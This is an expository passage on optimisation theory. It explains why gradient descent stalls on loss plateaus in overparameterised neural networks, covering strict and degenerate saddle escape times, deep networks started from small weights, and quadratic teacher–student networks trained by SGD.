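# Why gradient descent stalls on plateaus in overparameterised neural networks

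## Plateaus, saddles and training time

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, using a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the outputs match a set of examples. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates how the error responds to a small change in each weight, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The error rarely falls smoothly. It may drop fast, barely move for thousands of steps, then drop again. A plateau is a period in which the error hardly changes although further training would still lower it.

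Plateaus are most puzzling in overparameterised networks, which have more capacity than their task needs, because these networks usually have a huge number of weight settings that achieve the lowest possible error. Gradient descent often finds one of these settings easily, but their existence doesn't limit how long it takes to reach one. Every training run has a finite budget, and as Rawal and DeWeese (2026) point out in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, whatever has not emerged when the budget runs out is missing from the final model.

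### Loss, gradient descent and gradient flow

Let θ stand for all the weights together and f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x. Given n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ, a common choice of training loss is half the mean squared error:

L(θ) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

It helps to picture L as the height of a landscape over a space with one dimension per weight. The gradient ∇L points uphill, and gradient descent steps the other way:

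θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. As η shrinks, the sequence of steps approaches a smooth curve that obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). This limit is called gradient flow, and one unit of gradient-flow time corresponds to 1/η steps. Much of the theory uses gradient flow because a differential equation is easier to solve than a long recursion. *MLPGradientFlow* (Brea, Martinelli and colleagues, 2023) describes software that follows the curve numerically for small networks.

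Calculating the full gradient over a large training set takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it at each step from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is noisy but correct on average. One-pass SGD, or online learning, uses each example only once, so every batch is fresh data. The population loss, or generalisation error, is the expected error on fresh data from the same source. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) expresses each step of one-pass SGD as a gradient-descent step on the population loss plus a random term, which has mean zero and variance inversely proportional to the batch size.

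Training loss and generalisation error can be lowest at different weights. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, study targets that equal a true function plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ, and measure generalisation error against the true function. A network that computes the true function then has zero generalisation error, but its training loss averages τ²/2, which is 0.005 for τ = 0.1. They prove that, for almost every draw of the noise, no weights that compute the true function are a stationary point of the training loss. Gradient descent that reaches such weights will therefore move away, towards weights that fit the noise. Without noise, weights that compute the true function minimise both measures, because their training loss is also zero.

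### Two meanings of "overparameterised"

In *Escaping Saddle-Points Faster under Interpolation-like Conditions*, Roy, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) use "overparameterised" in the sense familiar from practical deep learning, where a model has enough capacity to interpolate its training data, or fit every example almost perfectly.

The other meaning comes from teacher–student models, in which a fixed network (the teacher) produces the labels and a second network (the student) trains to match them. Here, overparameterised means that the student has more hidden units, the units between input and output, than the teacher. A student with at least as many hidden units as its teacher can in principle copy it and reach zero loss, so the experimenter knows the best solution in advance and can see how far short of it a run has stopped. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized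 quadratic networks* (2026) analyses this setting.

Neither meaning of "overparameterised" implies the other. For example, if a teacher has 4 hidden units and a student has 8, with 100 inputs each, the student has twice the units it needs. But it has only 808 weights, 800 into the hidden units and 8 out of them, which is far too few to reproduce 10,000 noisy labels exactly.

### Four states that look alike on a loss curve

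A flat loss curve can occur in at least four different situations, and distinguishing them requires a few terms. A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures in different directions, positive where the loss curves up and negative where it curves down. A critical point is a local minimum if no nearby point has lower loss, a global minimum if no point anywhere has lower loss, and a saddle if the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

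In a saddle region the gradient is tiny because a critical point is close, but the loss will eventually fall along a downhill direction. In a very slow approach to a global minimum, the landscape is so flat in some directions that the remaining error decays as a power of time instead of exponentially. Gradient descent never escapes a true local minimum above the global one, and the noise of SGD frees the weights only rarely if the surrounding barrier is high. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fourth case, in which the loss keeps falling, ever more slowly, along paths where the output weights of at least two neurons grow without limit and with opposite signs.

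| State | Effect of running longer | Gradient | Hessian eigenvalues | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle region | Loss eventually drops, often sharply | Small, then grows again | At least one negative, or only zeros in the downhill directions | Stay moderate |
| Slow approach to a global minimum | Loss creeps towards its lowest value | Shrinks steadily | None clearly negative, some near zero | Settle |
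| Local minimum | Loss stays above the best value | Goes to zero | None negative | Stop moving |
| Endless channel | Loss falls for ever, hardly at all | Tiny, never quite zero | Smallest near zero, largest keeps growing | Some output weights diverge |

These tests are less clear-cut in practice than in the table. Brea and colleagues trained students on noise-free labels, always with at least as many hidden units as the teacher, so the students could reach zero loss up to rounding error (around 10⁻³²). They ran 10,000 steps of an accurate differential-equation solver and then up to 300,000 steps of Newton's method, which uses the Hessian to choose its steps. Almost 20% of the runs still had not fully converged. A tiny gradient and a smallest eigenvalue near zero were not enough to establish convergence, since some points with both properties were probably still moving towards a global minimum.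 Another run with a similar loss and gradient was probably stuck in a local minimum. Brea and colleagues had to inspect the weights to judge which case applied.

### The 2014 case for saddles

Stalled training used to be commonly blamed on bad local minima. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that saddles were the usual cause, because the functions being minimised have so many dimensions. If a coin toss decided the sign of each curvature at a critical point of a random function of N variables, the point would be a local minimum only if all N curvatures were positive. For N = 100, the chance of that is about one in 10³⁰.

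The signs of a real Hessian's eigenvalues are not independent like coin flips, but a result from statistical physics by Bray and Dean, which Dauphin and colleagues used, points to a similar conclusion. For random Gaussian functions in high dimensions, critical points concentrate on a curve where the fraction of negative curvatures rises with the loss. Critical points far above the global minimum are therefore almost all saddles, and almost all local minima have a loss close to the global minimum. Many curvatures at the high-loss saddles are close to zero, which produces plateaus that look like local minima.

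Because a network's loss is not a random function, Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on a small network with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken versions of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They searched for critical points with Newton's method and saw the same rising curve. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) later cast serious doubt on that measurement. Newton's method can stall where the gradient is not zero but points in a direction of zero curvature. Frye and colleagues ran a version of the method 100 times on a small network that learns to reproduce shrunken MNIST images. Only 14% of the runs ended at likely critical points, 28% ended in these "gradient-flat" regions, and the rest ended in neither. The points they found still reproduced the 2014 curve, although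 most were not critical, so the original experiment had probably found gradient-flat regions too. Frye and colleagues also cite proofs that bad local minima exist for almost all network architectures. The 2014 paper is now mainly of historical interest, because it turned attention to saddles but its numerical evidence is in doubt.

Its explanation of why gradient descent is slow near saddles has held up better. Gradient descent moves in the right direction there, but its steps are small because their size is proportional to the curvature times the distance from the saddle.

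### Leaving a strict saddle

A strict saddle has at least one direction of clearly negative curvature. Let x be the distance of the weights from the saddle along that direction, and −λ the curvature. Close to the saddle the loss is L₀ − (λ/2)x², where L₀ is its value at the saddle itself. The slope is −λx, and gradient flow moves against the slope:

dx/dt = λx, so x(t) = ε e^(λt)

where ε is the distance at the start. Let δ be the distance at which the weights have clearly left the saddle. Setting x(t) = δ and solving gives the escape time:

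t = ln(δ/ε) / λ

With ε = 0.0001, δ = 1 and λ = 0.1, this is about 92 time units. With λ = 0.01 it is about 921. At a step size of 0.01, those are roughly 9,200 and 92,000 steps of gradient descent. The time depends much more on the curvature than on the starting distance. For λ = 0.1, starting ten times closer to the saddle adds only 23 units, whatever the original distance.

The same formula explains the shape of the curve. At distance x, the loss has fallen by (λ/2)x². In the example with λ = 0.1, halfway through the escape x is 0.01 and the loss has fallen by 0.000005, out of an eventual 0.05. After three quarters of the time, x is 0.1 and the loss has made 1% of its drop, so the other 99% comes in the last quarter. The growth is exponential throughout, but at first it is too small to see. Real plateaus can follow this exponential law closely. In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of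 one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, the overlaps between student and teacher units, which measure how closely their weight vectors align, follow it to leading order.

### Degenerate saddles

At a degenerate saddle the downhill directions have zero curvature. Furman and colleagues model this case with a loss that falls as L₀ − c·xᵏ, where k is greater than 2. Gradient flow then gives dx/dt = c·k·x^(k−1), and integrating from ε to δ yields

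t = (ε^(2−k) − δ^(2−k)) / (c·k·(k−2))

For small ε this grows like a power of 1/ε, whereas for the strict saddle it grew only logarithmically. The table shows the difference, with δ = 1 and the coefficient of x on the right-hand side set to 0.1 throughout.

| Starting distance ε | Strict: dx/dt = 0.1x | k = 3: dx/dt = 0.1x² | k = 4: dx/dt = 0.1x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 | 990 | about 50,000 |
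| 0.001 | 69 | 9,990 | about 5 million |
| 0.0001 | 92 | 99,990 | about 500 million |

So small initial weights delay escape from a strict saddle only mildly, but can delay it severely at a degenerate one. Rawal and DeWeese find both laws in deep networks that start from very small weights.

Furman and colleagues give an extreme example using tree tensor networks, in which simple multilinear maps feed into one another along the branches of a tree. The target function is parity, which is whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of ones. They prove that these models have no bad local minima among minimum-norm weight settings (those with the smallest weights that compute a given function). But they also find a saddle at a half-learned solution, near which the loss can fall at most in proportion to the distance from the saddle raised to the power n/2 + 1. For 20 bits that power is 11,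 and the formula with k = 11 gives a time proportional to ε⁻⁹. Training can therefore be impractically slow even without bad local minima. They caution that under SGD a high-order saddle may be necessary but not sufficient for this kind of difficulty, because noise might still lead to an escape.

### "Eventually" and "in finite time"

Both escape formulas give an infinite time when ε = 0, that is, when the starting weights have no component in a downhill direction. For strict saddles this essentially never happens. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proves that gradient descent from a random start, with a small enough constant step size, has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle. One example in the paper is the function ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², which has a saddle at the origin and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Only starting points exactly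 on the x-axis converge to the saddle, and a randomly chosen point has zero probability of lying on that axis.

Gradient descent started at a random point almost never converges to a strict saddle. Near such a saddle, the points that converge to it lie on a sheet of lower dimension than the whole space, so the sheet has no volume. For small steps the gradient-descent update is smooth and reversible, so the set of all earlier points that lead onto the sheet has no volume either. Lee and colleagues' proof rules out all strict saddles at once only if they are countable, for instance isolated from one another, but networks have whole lines of saddles. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers: Non-Isolated Critical Points and Invariant Regions* (2016) extends the result to critical points that are not isolated. The theorem still doesn't cover saddles with no direction of negative curvature.

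This asymptotic result also doesn't bound how long convergence takes. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018), a survey, warns that convergence with probability one need not be fast, and Roy and colleagues think such purely asymptotic results have limited practical consequence. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017), Du, Lee and colleagues showed how slow convergence can be by building a smooth function of d variables on which gradient descent must pass d strict saddles in a row before it reaches a minimum.

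The strict-saddle formula explains why the delays grow. While the weights leave the first saddle along one coordinate, the next coordinate has upward curvature μ and shrinks like e^(−μt). The weights therefore reach the second saddle much closer to the wrong line than they started. Because the escape time depends on the logarithm of that distance, the exponential shrinkage adds a delay proportional to the time already spent. Each departure comes at least (λ + μ)/λ times as late as the one before, so the delays compound. With the constants Du and colleagues use, this factor is about 3.7, so escaping ten saddles takes at least 136,000 steps and escaping twenty takes nearly 70 billion.

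In their simulations with d = 5 and d = 10, each plateau was longer than the last by a fixed ratio, as the theory predicts. Perturbed gradient descent, which adds a small random displacement whenever the gradient gets too small, took about the same time at every saddle. The displacement resets ε, so the delays cannot compound. It is less clear whether the ordinary noise of SGD has the same effect, since that noise does not necessarily push in every direction.

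Du and colleagues' result holds for ordinary random starting points, whether drawn uniformly from a cube or from a Gaussian. It also doesn't require many dimensions, since Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, obtains exponential escape times from a well-behaved function of two variables. But Du and colleagues designed their function to slow gradient descent, and it is not the loss of any neural network. They leave open the possibility that functions with special structure behave better, and give the example of finding a matrix square root, where gradient descent from a reasonable random start stays away from all the saddles.

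## A deep network that starts from very small weights

A network's weights normally start as small random numbers. Rawal and DeWeese study what happens when these numbers are so small that the network's output is almost zero. Training then begins with a plateau, and they derive how its length depends on the data and on the number of layers that start small.

Their networks are fully connected. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies an activation function σ to every result, and the last layer combines its inputs into a single number. They assume that σ is smooth, with σ(0) = 0 and a positive slope at zero, which covers tanh, GELU and SiLU. They train the student by gradient flow on the squared population loss, with labels from a teacher that has one hidden layer. The student can have many more layers and units than the teacher, so it is overparameterised in the teacher–student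 sense.

### Why small weights make a flat start

The simplest example has one unit per layer and no activation function, so the output is w₁w₂…w_L·x. If x has mean zero and variance one, and Γ is the average of y times x, gradient flow gives

dwᵢ/dt = (Γ − w₁w₂…w_L) × (product of all the other weights)

Layers with small weights shrink both the signal on its way to the output and the gradient on its way back. With four weights of 0.01, the output is 10⁻⁸x. The product of the other three weights is 10⁻⁶, so each weight grows at only a millionth of Γ.

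The point where all weights are zero is a saddle whose type depends on the network's depth. With two layers, the loss near it changes as −Γw₁w₂, which has negative curvature along w₁ = w₂, so the saddle is strict. With L layers, the leading term is a product of L weights, and all derivatives of order below L vanish at the saddle. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) describes the same change for matrices of any width, with a strict saddle at depth two and a degenerate one at greater depths.

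### The escape law

Rawal and DeWeese start the first r layers at a small scale ε and the others at a scale of about one. The data enter the analysis through the signal strength Γ = ‖E[yx]‖, the length of the average of label times input. On a finite training set, this is the length of (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ. A layer's gain is the factor by which it stretches the signal, and escape is the moment when the geometric mean of the r small gains reaches a fixed small threshold ϑ. The table leaves out constants and sets Γ = 1 in the last two columns.

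| Small layers | Escape time | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 1/Γ | 1 | 1 |
| r = 2 | (1/Γ) ln(1/ε) | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| r = 3 | (1/Γ) ε⁻¹ | 100 | 1,000 |
| r = 4 | (1/Γ) ε⁻² | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

At a step size of 0.01, the 10,000 units of time for r = 4 correspond to a million steps of gradient descent. The total depth, width and activation affect only the constant factor in the delay. So the delay grows only logarithmically in 1/ε for a very deep network with two small layers, but as 1/ε² for a four-layer network whose layers are all small.

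The gradient on a small layer contains the product of the other small layers. If only one layer is small, nothing suppresses its gradient and there is no saddle nearby. If two are small, each grows at a rate proportional to the other's size, which gives the exponential growth of a strict saddle. With three or more, the growth rate scales with a higher power of the weights, and the saddle is degenerate.

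### Why the small layers grow together

Suppose all r small weights in the one-unit chain equal w, and let c be the product of the remaining weights, which barely move. The equation above becomes dw/dt ≈ cΓw^(r−1). For r = 1, the weight grows at a constant rate. For larger r, this is the escape equation solved earlier for strict and degenerate saddles, and its solutions give the laws in the table.

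This calculation assumes that the small weights stay equal, which follows from a conservation law in the linear chain. Multiplying each weight's equation by the weight itself gives the same right-hand side for every layer, so all the squared weights change at the same rate and their differences stay constant. In a linear network with matrices, the difference between adjacent layers' squared norms (the sums of their squared entries) stays constant.

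A nonlinear activation breaks this conservation. Rawal and DeWeese calculate by how much:

d/dt (‖W_{ℓ+1}‖² − ‖W_ℓ‖²) = 2 E[⟨W_{ℓ+1}ᵀ g_{ℓ+1}, φ(z_ℓ)⟩], with φ(z) = zσ′(z) − σ(z)

Here z_ℓ holds the inputs to layer ℓ's activation function, and g_{ℓ+1} is the gradient of one example's loss with respect to z_{ℓ+1}. The identity is exact for any smooth activation and any differentiable loss. If σ is a straight line through the origin, φ is zero and the conservation law holds again. For tanh, φ(z) is about −(2/3)z³ for small z, so its magnitude at z = 0.01 is less than a millionth. The balance between layers therefore hardly changes while the signals are small. Since the differences start at around ε², a layer can't grow far beyond ε unless the other small layers do too.

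The rest of the proof reduces the network to two numbers. These are the squared gain of the first layer, Y, and the correlation λ between a linearised version of the network and the linear part of the target. Y grows at a rate proportional to λ, and λ grows at a rate of at least a constant times Y^(r−1). Together these imply that dY/dt is at least a constant times ΓY^(r/2), which has the same form as the chain equation, with Y in place of w². A matching upper bound on the growth rate rules out a faster escape.

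The proof must also show that the nonlinear errors stay small throughout. It assumes a list of loose bounds, considers the first time one of them could fail, and derives a contradiction by showing that tighter bounds hold at that time. The same argument shows that the layers outside the small group move by only about ϑ² before escape, which justifies treating them as fixed.

### Tests of the law

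The theorem leaves a constant undetermined for each r. Rawal and DeWeese simulated gradient flow for r = 1 to 6, with 12 random starts per setting. They set the constant using the smallest ε, and the resulting predictions closely matched the simulations at the remaining scales.

To test Γ, they changed the angle between two equally strong teacher features. As the features increasingly cancelled, Γ fell and the escape time rose in proportion to 1/Γ, even though each feature's own contribution stayed the same. They also compared Γ with other summaries of the target across 18 conditions, fitting the constant on 17 and predicting the remaining one. The typical error was 0.81% for Γ and 49% for the sum of the separate feature strengths, which ignores cancellation.

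A further test at r = 4 compared tanh, GELU and SiLU for ε between 0.12 and 0.6 times the threshold. Escape times varied by a factof about 35, while the quantity that should be constant drifted by less than 10% for each activation, mostly at the largest ε. This supports the exponent well, although the range is narrow and the million-step plateau in the example above lies well outside it.

They also used real images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 as inputs, with targets that included the actual class labels. Constants taken from MNIST also predicted the CIFAR-10 escape times, and the predictions held up under ordinary gradient descent and SGD. In all of these experiments, they deliberately scaled down the first layers. The results confirm the law for networks that start this way, but don't show how often networks in practical use do.

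### Several features, one escape

Rawal and DeWeese prove that a network with a single output learns the target's features together during the first escape, rather than one at a time with a plateau before each. With one output, E[yx] is a single vector, however many features the teacher has. The small network grows along its direction, so the network's correlations with the features rise in fixed proportions. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and perpendicular features of strengths 3 and 4, the correlations stay in the ratio 3 to 4, and Γ is proportional to √(3² + 4²) = 5. The network therefore escapes sooner than it would with either feature alone.

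In a simulation with three features, the curve for one feature predicted the other two without any fitting.

The escape along this direction can remove only part of the loss. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, that part is at most the share of the target's variance that a linear function explains. That share is about 93% when the target is a single tanh feature and the inputs are Gaussian, but it could be much smaller for a strongly curved target.

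### The staircase in deep linear networks

Separate plateaus do appear when the network has several outputs, because the average of label times input is then a matrix. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into independent input–output patterns, or modes, each with a strength s. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training of linear networks in these terms. For two weight matrices, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights aligned with the modes, the strength u that the network has learned for a mode obeys

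τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each mode follows an S-shaped curve and reaches half its strength after roughly (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀), where u₀ is its initial value. For modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 that start at 10⁻⁶, the times are about 1.9, 3.6 and 6.9 in units of τ. Every mode grows from the beginning, but the loss curve shows a plateau before each one becomes large.

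In simulations, linear networks that started from small random weights stayed close to these curves. A tanh network trained on the same task did too, though Saxe and colleagues expected its match to depend on the problem.

They also trained linear networks with 3 to 100 layers of units on MNIST and found that the learning time levelled off with depth. This seems to contradict the power law, but the result differs because they started every network at the same end-to-end strength, 0.001, so a network with 99 weight matrices had a factor of about 0.93 in each. If each layer starts at 0.01 instead, the end-to-end strength shrinks by a factor of 100 with every extra layer.

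Jacot and colleagues dropped the assumption of aligned starting weights. For linear networks of depth L, they found that escape takes time of order ln(1/α) when L = 2 and α^−(L−2) when L is larger, where α scales all the initial weights. This is the critical-depth law with r = L. They proved that gradient flow then moves to a second saddle, where every weight matrix has rank one and so passes on a single direction. The proof covers almost every random start for networks of up to three layers, and at least half of random starts for deeper ones.

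They conjecture that training continues from saddle to saddle, with the learned matrix gaining rank each time. Their four-layer network, fitted to a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3, did show three plateaus. The proof doesn't extend to the later saddles because the weights might approach the next saddle along an unlucky direction from which escape is harder, and because in deep networks the loss has a different shape there than at the origin.

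Their experiments also show that the effect of width on the plateaus depends on how the initial weights scale with it. They gave each weight a variance of w^(−γ), where w is the number of units per hidden layer. A layer then multiplies the length of a typical vector by about w^((1−γ)/2), so for γ = 2, going from 100 to 1,000 units reduces that factor from 0.1 to about 0.03. In four-layer networks with γ above 1, the plateaus grew longer with width. At γ = 1 their length was the same for 100 and 1,000 units, and below 1 they disappeared as width increased. Width matters here mainly because it changes the layer scale ε.

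Small initial weights can help a network generalise, which partly explains the interest in them. Jacot and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one from 20% of its entries. Networks with large initial weights did no better than predicting zero everywhere, while the test error of those with small initial weights approached zero.

### Staged learning in two-layer networks

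*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar staircase for two-layer networks with nonlinear units. It divides the neurons into dormant ones, with weights near zero, and active ones. During a plateau the active neurons are in equilibrium, and each dormant neuron turns towards the direction in which its output correlates best with the remaining error. The paper calls this correlation the neuron's utility. The first neuron to accumulate enough utility becomes active, all active neurons readjust, and the loss drops, after which the cycle repeats.

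The amount of utility a neuron needs depends on its starting norm ε and on κ, the degree of the utility's lowest-order term in the neuron's weights. The threshold is ln(1/ε) for κ = 2 and (ε^−(κ−2) − 1)/(κ−2) for larger κ. A neuron that squares its input has κ = 3, so even a shallow network can have a power-law delay. Kunin and colleagues prove that, in the limit of tiny initial weights, their procedure matches gradient flow for diagonal linear networks, which learn one coefficient per input. For other networks, the evidence for the match is experimental.

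*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) argues that whether extra width shortens these plateaus depends on what separates the stages. In linear networks, different modes grow at different speeds across all units, so adding units changes little. In networks whose units are quadratic in their weights, the stages are separated because units that start from different values grow apart. Under dv/dt = v², a unit that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 at time 99, when a unit that started at 0.005 has only reached 0.0099. A wider network has more starting values, closer together, so its plateaus are shorter. Simulations of linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention layers in language models, confirmed this. The paper analyses the dynamics of only two-layer networks, and Zhang, Saxe and Latham expect that tanh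 networks generally don't follow the staircase, since a tanh network's weights don't stay rank-one even if they start that way.

### Where the law stops

The critical-depth law holds only when Γ is positive. If the label has no linear correlation with the input, as with some targets that depend only on squares, the leading drive vanishes and any escape happens on a different timescale. The theorem also assumes that the initial network correlates positively with the target's linear part. Flipping the sign of the output weights reverses the sign of this correlation, so a random initialization that is symmetric in sign satisfies the assumption at most half the time.

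It covers only smooth activations. For ReLU, which has a kink at zero, *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) shows that the best escape direction is close to rank one in the deeper layers.

The law describes only the first escape. The same argument cannot simply be repeated once the small layers reach the threshold ϑ, because other directions in those layers may still be far smaller and may cause new delays when the network begins to fit the nonlinear part of the target. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists saddle-to-saddle dynamics over the whole of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

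## A quadratic network that must find a hidden direction

The escape law for small weights doesn't cover a target made only of squares, because x and −x get the same label. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, by Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, analyses this case. The student's weights start at an ordinary size, but training still begins with a plateau because the label depends on only a few of the N input dimensions and the weights initially point in random directions.

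The teacher has p* hidden units and the student has p, and both square the input to each unit and average the results:

y = (1/p*) Σₗ (w*ₗ·x/√N)²

ŷ = (1/p) Σₖ (wₖ·x/√N)²

The N inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular and have length √N. The student trains by one-pass SGD on the squared error. It is overparameterised if p > p*. When p* = 1, the task is a version of phase retrieval, which recovers a signal from squared measurements and is used in X-ray crystallography and astronomy.

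### From N dimensions to a few overlaps

A student with 6 units and 10,000 inputs has 60,000 weights, but its population loss against a given three-unit teacher depends on only 39 numbers. For Gaussian inputs, the quantities wₖ·x/√N and w*ₗ·x/√N are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, so their covariances, called overlaps, determine their joint distribution. There are 18 overlaps between student and teacher units, ρₖₗ = wₖ·w*ₗ/N, and 21 among the student units, Qₖⱼ = wₖ·wⱼ/N. The diagonal entries Qₖₖ are the units' squared lengths divided by N, or norms for short.

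Each training example changes an overlap by an amount of order 1/N. The random parts average out over many examples, so for large N the overlaps follow deterministic differential equations. Bocchi and colleagues compared these equations with the average of ten simulated runs at N = 10,000, p = 6 and p* = 3, and the curves agreed closely. When the learning rate η is small, the equations reduce to gradient flow on the population loss, with time t = ηM/N, where M is the number of examples used so far.

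### Norms first, then the plateau

At a random start every norm is 1, while all other overlaps are around 1/√N, which is 0.01 for N = 10,000. The norms move first:

dQₖₖ/dt = (8/p) Qₖₖ [1 − (1/p)(Σᵣ Qᵣᵣ + 2Qₖₖ)]

The norms settle where the bracket is zero, which is at p/(p+2) if they are all equal. This is 0.6 for three units and 0.94 for thirty. The loss drops a little at this stage, from 1.33 to 1.07 for p = p* = 3, although the student has learned nothing about the teacher's directions. It then stays near 2/p* + 2/(p+2). The first term is the variance of the teacher's output, which is the error left by the best constant guess. The second comes from the student's output, which varies with irrelevant directions and is slightly too small on average.

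Once the norms have settled, the overlaps with the teacher obey, to leading order,

dρₖₗ/dt = (8/(p·p*)) ρₖₗ

Each student unit's overlap with the teacher grows exponentially, as expected near a strict saddle, starting from the small value it has by chance at random initialisation. The equation for each of these overlaps contains no other overlap, so student units don't help one another until the overlaps are large. Overlaps between student units shrink during the plateau, at rate 16/(p(p+2)). (The paper's main text prints this rate with a positive sign, but the full equations give decay.) Once the teacher overlaps are substantial, the loss drops in much less time than the plateau lasted.

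### What extra width saves

The growth rate contains a factor 1/p because each student unit contributes only 1/p of the output and receives a correspondingly small gradient. A learning rate proportional to p cancels this factor. To see whether widths should be compared at such a learning rate, Bocchi and colleagues numerically solved the full equations for p* = 3 at many learning rates. They found that the learning rate needing the least data to leave the plateau grew linearly with p. This result can't be derived from the small-learning-rate equations, where η only rescales time.

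With this scaling, time becomes t = (η/p)(M/N), and the average relative fall in the loss R since the start of the plateau is

⟨(R(0) − R(t))/R(0)⟩ = 4ε² (exp(16t/p*) − 1) / (1 + 2/p* − p/(p+2))

Here ε² is the variance of the initial overlaps, about 1/N. The exponent has 16 instead of 8 because the loss falls with the square of the overlaps. A wider student has more overlaps that can grow, but each contributes less to the output. These two effects cancel exactly, so the width p appears only in the denominator, which is the loss on the plateau. The table gives the time for the loss to fall by 10%.

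| Teacher units p* | Student units p | ε² | Time t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1/10,000 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 30 | 1/10,000 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 30 | 1/10,000 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 30 | 1/1,000,000 | 1.84 |

A student ten times as wide takes about 7% less time, and even an infinitely wide one would take only a little over 8% less. Doubling the number of teacher units increases the time by far more than that. At η/p = 0.01 and N = 10,000, the first two rows correspond to about 1.05 million and 0.98 million examples. If both students used the same learning rate, the wider one would need more than nine times as many examples as the narrower one.

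The formula holds only while the overlaps are small, so it describes just the start of the escape. It also gives the average fall in loss over random starts, and a single run can leave the plateau earlier or later.

Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) had already studied a teacher with one unit in *Escaping mediocrity*. They fixed the norms and allowed larger learning rates, at which the noise from single examples slows the growth of the overlaps. Averaging over more units reduces this effect, so a wider student can take larger steps relative to its width. Without label noise, and with the best learning rate at each width, a very wide student needs about six times fewer examples than a single unit. Most of this gain comes from the first few units, as their formula gives a factor of about 3.4 at p = 3 and 5.3 at p = 10. Width helps more here than in the small-step formula, but still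 only by a constant factor, and the number of examples needed grows as N log N at every width. In simulations with 20 and 50 units, training the output weights as well didn't noticeably change the escape.

Both analyses keep the width fixed while N grows. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) instead lets the teacher's and student's widths grow in proportion to N and trains on a fixed dataset. There, the amount of data needed for perfect recovery does depend on the student's width. Extremely wide networks trained with added noise can learn from close to the minimum possible amount of data, but *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) notes that they require exponential memory or running time.

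### Few ways down, many flat directions

The Hessian shows why the plateau is so flat. The student's pN weights give pN curvatures at the saddle. Bocchi and colleagues calculated that p·p* of them are negative, p(p+1)/2 are positive, and all the others are zero. The ratio of escape directions to flat ones is

p* / (N − p* − p/2 − 1/2)

which is about p*/N. For N = 10,000 and p* = 3, a student with 3 units has 9 escape directions and 29,985 flat ones. A student with 30 units has 90 and 299,445, which is almost the same ratio. Extra units add ways down and flat directions in nearly equal proportion.

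For a single student unit with fixed norm and a single teacher unit, Arnaboldi and colleagues compare the landscape to a flat golf course with one hole. The ratio alone doesn't determine the escape time. Each escape direction has curvature −8/(p·p*), so a larger p* directly slows the escape. N affects the escape time because a random start lies closer to the saddle, along the escape directions, in higher dimensions.

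### A continuous set of solutions

Training can end at more than one solution. Suppose the student and teacher both have two units. The sum of squares u₁² + u₂² is the squared distance of the point (u₁, u₂) from the origin, so it doesn't change when the axes are rotated. The student can therefore match the teacher perfectly with weight vectors that are rotated mixtures of the teacher's, and the teacher's individual units cannot be recovered from any amount of data.

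In general, let W and W* be the matrices whose rows are the student's and teacher's weight vectors. The zero-loss solutions are

W = √(p/p*) S W*

where S is any p × p* matrix with perpendicular columns of length one. They form a smooth surface of dimension p·p* − p*(p*+1)/2. This is 12 for p = 6 and p* = 3, and 3 for p = p* = 3, so the surface exists even without overparameterisation. Surplus units add further directions at each solution in which the curvature is zero although the loss does rise at higher order.

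Gradient descent ends at the point on this surface nearest to where it started. Bocchi and colleagues first find that point by minimising the distance from the initial weights, which gives

S = ρ₀ (ρ₀ᵀρ₀)^(−1/2)

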